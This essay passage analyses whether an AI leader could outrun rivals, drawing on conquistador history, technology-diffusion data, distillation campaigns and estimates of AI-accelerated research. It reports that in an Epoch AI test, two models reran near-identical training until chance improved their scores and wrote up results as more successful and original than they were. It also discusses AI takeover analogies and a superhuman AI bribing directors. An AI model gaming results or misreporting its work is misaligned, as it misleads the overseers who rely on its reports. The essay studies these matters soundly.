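Dominik Lukeš, responding to Kokotajlo's predictions, said that the Europeans did not conquer these places in the sense we usually mean. He described the Portuguese as a very minor power among the many around India, with precarious holdings in East Africa and nothing of note in China or Japan. Kokotajlo answered that a people is conquered once it has lost any realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst effects take a century to arrive. This definition is sensible for AI, where the concern is losing control for good. It fits Mexico after 1521 much better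 than the Indian Ocean, where a ruler who lost a port could still keep the rest of his kingdom.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had chosen his cases because they succeeded. He replied that three such successes from one small region in one short period could hardly be a coincidence, and that there were few comparable failures. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no other empire of that size that the Spanish had tried and failed to conquer. He had also predicted, from Cortés and Pizarro alone, that he would find a similar case elsewhere, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching.

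The prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for another successful conqueror, and in a period with dozens of expeditions he would probably have found one even if most had failed. The three cases are also not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. They are good evidence that Spain and Portugal shared some real advantage, but much weaker evidence of how often such an advantage leads to conquest.

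When someone at the talk asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Combined with his three examples of success, that gives a success rate of 20 to 33 percent, which would be alarmingly high for such small forces. But the count is very rough, and most of the failed parties never found an empire to attack.

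The better-known failures are similar. Hernando de Soto spent years in what is now the south-eastern United States looking for cities of gold that did not exist. Alvarado led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, and found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. Cortés himself later led expeditions to Honduras and California, where, in Restall's view, he proved incompetent. The Spaniards also had much less success against the Maya. Lukeš thinks political fragmentation made the Maya more resilient.

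Few of these expeditions lost to a large, intact empire, so they do not refute Kokotajlo. But they suggest that a conqueror's qualities matter less than what there is to conquer, because Cortés fared worse in Honduras than in Mexico even though he had far more experience by then.

Kokotajlo also admitted to a vague worry that the conquistadors had simply been lucky, and that an "anthropic selection effect" might explain their luck, since we can only observe a history that led to our own existence, however improbable its events. He did not find this plausible. Ordinary selection is the more serious problem, because people tell the story of Cortés in Mexico far more often than that of Cortés in Honduras.

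### Conquest without growth

The conquests refute the claim that a conqueror must first outgrow everyone else. Cortés began with far less than the majority share that Davidson's leading country needs. He won in about two years by taking over cities, armies and tribute that other people had built up, which is much quicker than producing them.

Unlike compounding growth, compounding through allies stops when nobody nearby is left to defeat or recruit, and it does not by itself make anyone more productive. Spain made the most spectacular conquests of the sixteenth century and drew so much silver from the Americas that prices rose across Europe, yet it is not among the successive leaders in Broadberry's income series.

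A lead in power can therefore appear long before a lead in income, or without one. In 1518, comparing the size of economies would not have warned the Aztecs of the Spanish conquest. They would have learned more by asking how many of their subjects and neighbours would side with well-armed foreigners.

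## Does faster copying help the leader or those behind?

Cortés could recruit thousands of Tlaxcalans, but he could not make more Spaniards, and the Aztecs could not quickly breed horses or forge steel. A trained AI model, by contrast, is easy to copy.

A leader can run more copies of its own model, which widens its lead until it runs out of computing power. Rivals can reproduce the model's abilities, which narrows the lead. Wider use of the technology by ordinary people and firms barely changes who is ahead at the frontier, but it largely determines which countries get richer. Selling access to a model affects all three, because it brings in money for more chips, gives rivals answers they can imitate and puts the model to use.

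### Running more copies

Suppose a leader and a rival have the same model, but the leader has four times as many chips and so can put four times as many copies to work on research. In Ord's model, research speed is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to the power λ, which is below 1, so the leader's speed advantage is less than fourfold. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the leader's research goes twice as fast as the rival's, provided that the copies work together.

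Someone who stole the leader's model but had only a tenth as many chips would do research about a third as fast. Stealing or publishing a model therefore does not let everyone do research equally fast, and America's large share of the world's AI chips would matter even if Chinese models were just as good.

### How earlier technologies spread

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 major technologies of the last two centuries in 139 countries. For the telephone, for example, it compares the number of lines in each country with the size of its economy. Plotted over time, the results form a curve with much the same shape in every country. The curve starts later in countries with a longer adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use there. It runs lower where intensity of use is lower because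 the technology has arrived but fewer people use it, as happened with the spinning jenny in France.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, and countries outside the West used a technology on average 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did. Lags shrank over the two centuries, most of all in the countries that had been slowest to adopt. But the gap between rich and poor countries in intensity of use is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

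Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them were alone enough to multiply the income gap by 2.9, raising the ratio from 1.9 to about 5.5. The actual increase was 3.9 times, so they count these differences as 75 percent of the rise. Much of the nineteenth-century divergence came from adoption lags, because poorer countries got the new machines decades late. Comin and Mestieri attribute the twentieth-century divergence to intensity of use.

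So technologies reached poor countries faster and faster while incomes moved further apart. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged, though they mention taxes, interest groups that block a technology, and a lack of things it depends on, such as roads for cars or credit to buy machines. Their grouping of countries exaggerates the divergence somewhat because it counts Japan as Western, which puts a country that started poor and caught up among the leaders from the beginning.

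AI looks like an extreme case of the twentieth-century pattern. A chatbot can reach most of the world on the day of its release, yet the Council of Economic Advisers found that low-income countries hardly use the technology. Cheaper hardware will help only partly. An August 2025 study listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, but a household without reliable electricity cannot run one.

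### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. To measure the lag, its researchers combined many tests into one index of ability. For each day, they then found the last date on which the frontier had been at a similar level to the best open-weight model. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

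The researchers defined "similar" generously. To allow for measurement error, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average gap was six months. The choice of method therefore changes the estimated gap by more than the rise from three months to four.

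Epoch AI also compared countries. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of its index came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two comparisons now largely measure the same thing.

Even for a single model the answer depends on the test. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it, as did UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared its score on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with those of earlier closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. They matched it to these models:

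| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, longer cyber exercises | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

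Figures from the autumn are near the top of this range. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October it put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind in cyber skills. These tests are narrower than the index, so they don't prove the gap is growing. In cyber skills, UK AISI had found earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind, so by its tests the followers had gained ground by June. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall. A lag of four to eight months fits nearly all of these results, and they show no clear trend.

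News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, gives scores on Epoch's index of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The gap is 3 percent, but some weak models from 2023 score about 90 on the same index. On the Artificial Analysis index, where models from 2023 score near the bottom, Claude Fable 5 scores 60 and GLM-5.2 scores 51, a gap of 15 percent.

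Points on a single index are more useful for tracking a gap over time. SCSP reads Epoch's chart as showing that the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. A steadily compounding lead would not have shrunk so much, so over this period diffusion was at least as strong as whatever was helping the leader.

All these comparisons probably make the followers look closer than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. If a leader held each model back for three months and its rivals released theirs immediately, the real gap would be seven months when the public gap was four. Test scores also do not measure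 how many copies of a model a developer can run.

### How rivals catch up

Some of what rivals need is public. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer. In Davidson's view, even that announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it showed other developers which approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, about four months later. DeepSeek had copied American training techniques and also improved on them.

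Distillation takes more from the leader. A developer sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. If the answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn to reason in a similar way. The developer doesn't need the original model file, and may pay the leader for every question.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an enormous scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on questions while hiding who sent them. The agencies say that distillation saves these companies time and money and is the core of how they develop AI.

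Most of the numbers come from the American developers. According to SCSP, Anthropic said that four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 28.8 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba, over about six weeks in the spring of 2026. Another firm, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

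China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The technique is common, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. But the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry's answer does not address.

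Some large-scale distillation seems very likely, since Reuters also found signs of it in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out only in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, so it cannot have been trained on output from either.

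DeepSeek also accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported, which is few for a company that did so much to close the gap. SCSP itself accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that test scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also point to greater efficiency.

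Distillation can work quickly. Claude Fable 5 was on the market by mid-June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude Fable 5's answers. Kimi K3 came within 5 points of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. Either Moonshot did not try to copy those skills or they are harder to learn from answers.

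Hiring and theft can spread technology that a company neither publishes nor sells. An engineer who changes jobs brings unwritten knowledge, much as skilled gunners did in Europe. A spy or hacker who took the model file would get all the model's abilities at once. Davidson thinks spies and hackers account for only a small part of how technology generally spreads, and that publishing and selling matter more, though he says AI could be an exception.

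### What slows them down

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. This affects how many copies of a model a Chinese developer can run and how large a model it can train, but it does not stop the developer from training on the answers of American models. Reuters concludes that such distillation could therefore undercut the controls. It can undercut them only in part, because a company still needs chips to run the distilled model for its customers or its own research.

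The controls have also had effects their supporters may not have wanted. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies responded to the shortage by concentrating on open-source models built on "good enough" technology. That made models close to the frontier available to everyone, including countries with no AI industry. Bloomberg Intelligence similarly contrasts American companies that rely on plentiful chips with Chinese ones that get more out of fewer.

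The American agencies advise companies to make distillation harder by looking for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and sharing what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers performs worse. If a company mistakenly suspected a legitimate customer, that customer would also get worse answers.

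These measures may be starting to work. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would still be within the range Epoch measured between 2023 and 2025.

The surest way to protect a model from distillation is not to sell it, because nobody can distill a model without access to its answers. But a company that withholds its best model gives up the income from it, and if a competitor sells something nearly as good, customers will buy that and rivals will distill it instead.

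### Would copying stop a runaway leader?

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection to his argument that one country could outgrow the world. The leader has to discover each new technology, but other countries can start from the finished product. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. It seems unrealistic to him to keep every chip, phone and robot from reaching other countries, and engineers may need to take apart only one to learn how to copy it.

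Davidson also doubts that the leading country would try hard enough to keep others from learning its technology. When an American firm sells an advanced machine abroad, both sides profit. The buyer's country also learns something about how to make such machines, which reduces America's future share of world output, but the seller bears little of that loss. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a while. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of a bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the economy.

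Kokotajlo replied that Davidson was thinking of a world in which people do the research, and people leak secrets, change jobs and take bribes. He argued that once AI systems do the work, the number of people who know the important secrets will fall towards zero. A foreign government cannot place a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre, and stopping AI systems from leaking should be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. Leaks and imitation happen at human speed, so they would not keep up if AI made research 100 times faster.

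Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but asked why copying would not speed up as well. Designing a machine is easier with an example to study than from nothing, and AI can help with both. The two had pictured different rivals. Kokotajlo imagined people trying to imitate the products of superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have powerful AI too, either their own or rented from the leader.

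Simple arithmetic shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the frontier gains g points a month, and a follower that does no research of its own closes a fraction c of the gap each month. The gap settles at g/c points, which puts the follower 1/c months behind. If the frontier now gains 1 point a month and the follower closes a quarter of the gap, tripling the speed of research could have these results:

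| | Frontier's gain per month | Share of gap closed per month | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| Research triples, copying also triples | 3 | 3/4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Research triples, copying stays the same | 3 | 1/4 | 12 | 4 |
| Research triples, copying halves | 3 | 1/8 | 24 | 8 |

If copying speeds up along with research, as Davidson suggests, the leader gains nothing in points. If copying stays at human speed, the lag in months stays the same but covers three times as much progress. If leaks also stop, the follower falls further behind in both months and points. As long as the frontier moves at a steady pace, copying keeps the gap from growing without limit. If the frontier keeps accelerating and copying does not, the gap keeps growing.

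Kokotajlo is probably right about leaks from people, though some people would presumably still need access to oversee the AI systems. But competitors can distill any product on sale without a leak, and this works just as well when AI systems have built the product. His argument therefore holds only if the leader withholds its best models as well as guarding its secrets. If automated research were already cutting off the flow of ideas, the lag should be getting longer. The slight rise in Epoch's average is consistent with that, but the shorter gap in UK AISI's cyber tests is not.

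The leader would also have knowledge to copy from other companies. Davidson points out that ASML and TSMC protect their knowledge by keeping it on machines without an internet connection and in their employees' heads. He expects a leader would need many months to replace what ASML knows. ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait for the second-placed AI developer to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks a superhuman AI would find ways around this, such as buying the company, hiring its staff or bribing its directors. The leader would then be relying on leaks through people, which it had prevented at its own company by automating the work.

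They also disagreed about who would profit from the use of AI. Davidson expects most new machines to come from factories outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Workers in Germany, for example, might follow instructions from American AI to convert their plant to build robots. If several AI companies competed for that business, the German firm might keep most of the profit, and it could use the same AI to learn how to make the robots itself. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more. If it also designed the robots, it would have a strong reason to stop its AI from helping anyone copy them.

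Kokotajlo answered that Europeans had built factories, mines, plantations and railways in colonies in Africa, the Americas and India, and Europe had still come out ahead. Davidson conceded that the comparison was chilling, but argued that the German government could tax the new factories, whereas colonial India did not control its own taxes. Kokotajlo accepted that countries in Germany's position would receive a good deal of money, but doubted that it would buy them the best AI or the best machines, since the leader would keep those for itself.

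## What changes when centuries become months?

In the nineteenth century, poor countries often got new machines decades after rich ones, whereas AI developers are only months apart. But the size of a gap depends more on how much the leader grows during the delay than on how long the delay lasts.

### How much growth fits into a lag

Suppose a follower moves along the same path as the leader, but D years later. If the leader grows at a steady rate of g a year, the leader's output is always (1 + g)ᴰ times the follower's. Some of the growth rates from earlier sections give these results:

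| Leader's growth | Where the rate comes from | Lag | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% a year | Britain, 1690s to 1830s | 100 years | 1.4 times |
| 2% a year | Leading economies since about 1880 | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| 3.5% a year | Median economist's forecast under rapid AI progress | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 18% a year | One estimate for a fully automated economy | 2 years | 1.4 times |
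| 18% a year | The same estimate | 10 years | 5.2 times |

At 18 percent a year, a fully automated economy would grow as much in ten years as Britain would have in nearly five centuries at its eighteenth-century rate. Being two years behind such an economy would therefore mean the same proportional gap as being a century behind eighteenth-century Britain.

The same calculation works for AI if we know how fast the frontier moves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year because developers find better methods. A developer whose methods are seven months out of date therefore needs 6 to the power 7/12, or about 2.8 times, as much computing power to train an equally good model. If the pace doubled,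 so that a sixfold fall took six months, the same developer would need about 8 times as much.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on how much ability a developer gains from extra computing power alone, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of models. Their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, so a seven-month lag could mean anything from no difference to a roughly tenfold one.

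On their scale, ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so the 2.8-fold efficiency gain from seven months of better methods adds only about 0.18 points. That is about a third of the 0.56-point gap between GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A rival with 2.8 times as many chips could cancel the difference. No test converts these points into money or military strength. A lead that size might hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it might matter a great deal if the better model could break into computers that the other could not.

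### Countries that adopt late

For whole economies, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses a fixed lag to estimate how much poor countries would lose by adopting AI late. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder whose grants include some to speed up growth in those countries.

In the model, either a person or a machine does each task in the economy. The share of tasks that machines do rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. Rich economies take 15 years to go from today's level to full automation, by which time they are growing at 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later.

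One reason for the delay would be low wages, which Allen also uses to explain why France was slow to adopt spinning machines. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, it saves $15,000 a year by replacing a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year by replacing a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on the money to buy machines, have less reliable electricity and fewer managers who can reorganise a firm, and depend more on farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work.

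In the model, such disadvantages delay adoption. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they become worth buying in the poor country about ten years later. If the cost halved every year, the delay would be just over three years. Faster cost declines would therefore shorten the lag, which gives followers some protection.

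Coefficient Giving also based its ten-year figure on Comin and Mestieri's data. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. Widespread use took longer. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

Under these assumptions, after 25 years the average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. By then these countries have just completed their own transition, so they have lost ten years of growth at full speed, which is why the ratio is so close to the 5.2 in the table. Over the whole period, their 5.4 billion people miss out on income worth $1.2 quadrillion today, about 11 times what the world now produces in a year. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion.

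Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many followers never catch up. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity and makes little productive use of computers, generations after these technologies arrived. The few countries that caught up started by selling goods made with cheap labour and reinvested what they earned. He asked how the next country would begin if machines take over that work.

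The reply concedes that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic. A country with poor infrastructure or a civil war might stop well short of full automation, and the gap would then keep growing. This strengthens the argument for helping such countries but makes the central numbers less useful, since they are based on a scenario in which even Mali reaches each level of automation ten years after America.

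Andersen's objection has the better historical evidence, and it also affects how we read the Great Divergence. A follower on the leader's path always reaches the point where the leader once was. Much of the world suffered something worse than a delay after 1800, which calculations of lags cannot explain.

The estimate also assumes that robots learn to do nearly all physical work. Coefficient Giving accepts that its main point would matter much less if they didn't, because poor countries could specialise in the work that machines still couldn't do. At the 3.5 percent growth a year that economists expect under rapid progress, a ten-year lag would mean only a 1.4-fold gap.

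What happens afterward matters as much as the lag. If growth stayed high everywhere, the fivefold gap would be permanent. If the boost from AI faded, followers would still be growing fast after the leaders had slowed down, and the gap would close. It would also close if later growth came from ideas that poor countries could copy for free, but in this model most of the gains come from expensive machines. If growth never stopped accelerating, the gap would keep widening rapidly.

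### Is AI research speeding itself up?

So far the leader's growth rate has been an assumption. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each use more than $7,000 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay. These figures show that AI is doing a lot of the work, but they don't show that the work is going faster.

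A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

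METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

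Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. If that description is fair, the redactions are an attempt to slow diffusion.

A doubling can also have other causes. Ho and colleagues found that progress across the whole industry nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, when AI was leading hardly any research, though their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. METR's baseline starts at almost the same time, so its doubling would come on top of that one.

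Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If each used to supply half of it and only methods have sped up, methods must now be improving three times as fast (half of 3 plus half of 1 makes 2). Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, labour must be 3 × 3, or 9, times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

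Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers had become so productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in methods as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both triple, progress triples, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up is below half, not 80 percent.

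The disagreement matters because a speed-up from chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying them at a faster rate, whereas a speed-up from AI labour could compound, since better models would do better research. Cotra thinks this could happen extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

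If research doubles in speed and then stays at that speed, the leader gets a larger lead, but not one that keeps growing faster. To conclude that growth is superexponential, we would need evidence that research speed keeps rising, and a single year of data looks much the same in both cases. Rivals also use AI in their research, so the gap may not grow at all.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a more demanding part of research, coming up with something new. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither had seen.

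On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human method. Its technique made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods the model knew. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and original than they were.

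The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. They did better but still could not match its results. So the difficulty was in carrying out the idea as well as having it.

An earlier experiment found a different division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

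These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. If AI writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs, researchers can test far more of their own ideas. Coming up with new ideas would then be one of Jones's weak links, the scarce task that limits the rest. But both experiments were small, and developers have since released stronger models. The experiments are better evidence that people still supplied the important ideas in mid-2026 than that people will keep doing so.

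### What stays slow

Even perfect researchers have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the round takes five and a half weeks, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the round would still take five weeks unless AI also found a way to run fewer or quicker experiments. In Cotra's model, the same tenfold improvement would make the search for better methods more than three times as fast, because extra thought can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. How far automated research can outpace the supply of chips depends largely on which estimate is closer to the truth.

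*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports the experiment on unpublished papers, also mentions the need for real-world data as a possible limit. Researchers running a medical trial, for instance, have to wait until patients get better or worse. Delays outside research are longer still. A power station usually takes years to plan and build, and electric motors needed about four decades to take over American factories.

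In an appendix to his Forethought article, Davidson asked whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. But intelligence alone does not produce goods, so the company would also need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and factories and machines are slow to build.

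Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If the company's machines could copy themselves fast enough to double every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine doublings.

He bet against this. He estimated that soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, physical capital would take about a year to double, which is already about 30 times as fast as economies have recently doubled their output. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that if a burst of software progress came first, the company might have far better technology by then, which made the scenario more plausible.

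The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow, but any factory owner who could rent a slightly weaker AI would be expanding too. Governments would have nine months to notice that a company was acquiring the industrial base of a great power.

Slow construction can also favour the leader. A rival can copy a method in months but needs years to build any chip factories and power stations it lacks. A leader that already has them could keep its lead in hardware long after its software had become common knowledge.

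### Who has time to respond?

Japan had decades to catch up with the Western powers. An American squadron under Matthew Perry forced its way into Edo Bay in 1853, and within five years Japan had signed treaties that limited its control over its tariffs. Reformers overthrew the shogunate in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent half its leadership abroad to study Western institutions, opened a railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

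Japan defeated Russia 52 years after Perry's arrival. Over that period, income per head in Britain, the leading economy, grew by roughly 1 percent a year, or about 70 percent in total. Japan could send students abroad, wait for them to come home and put them in charge of ministries, and the countries it was trying to catch up with would still be much the same. Western firms were also willing to sell to Japan. British shipyards built every battleship in the Japanese line at Tsushima, the decisive naval battle of the war with Russia.

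Japan is also a famous success. Countries needed time to respond, but time alone was not enough. China began building arsenals and modern warships in the 1860s and had about as long as Japan, but Japan defeated it in 1895.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would make AI developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the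 rules in their own favour.

Measured by the leader's progress, a 90-day lag is not so different from Japan's half-century. At a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, AI methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 in 90 days, or 2.4 if the pace has doubled. The comparison is rough because efficiency and income are different quantities. The fixed-lag calculation also stops being useful when applied to governments, which still depend on the calendar even if the size of the gap may not. Officials can use AI to draft a law overnight, but elections, court cases and negotiations with other countries take about as long as they ever did.

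METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar team could carry out one such investigation during the 90-day wait. It would have little time to spare and would need full access from the first day.

Noticing a speed-up also takes time. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method needed two to three months of test results to detect a doubling in the pace of progress. At Anthropic, the speed-up had begun around October 2025, and the public learned of METR's estimate in November 2026. By then, if the estimate is right, the company had made progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that the change is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

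The companies' own warning systems have been slow as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

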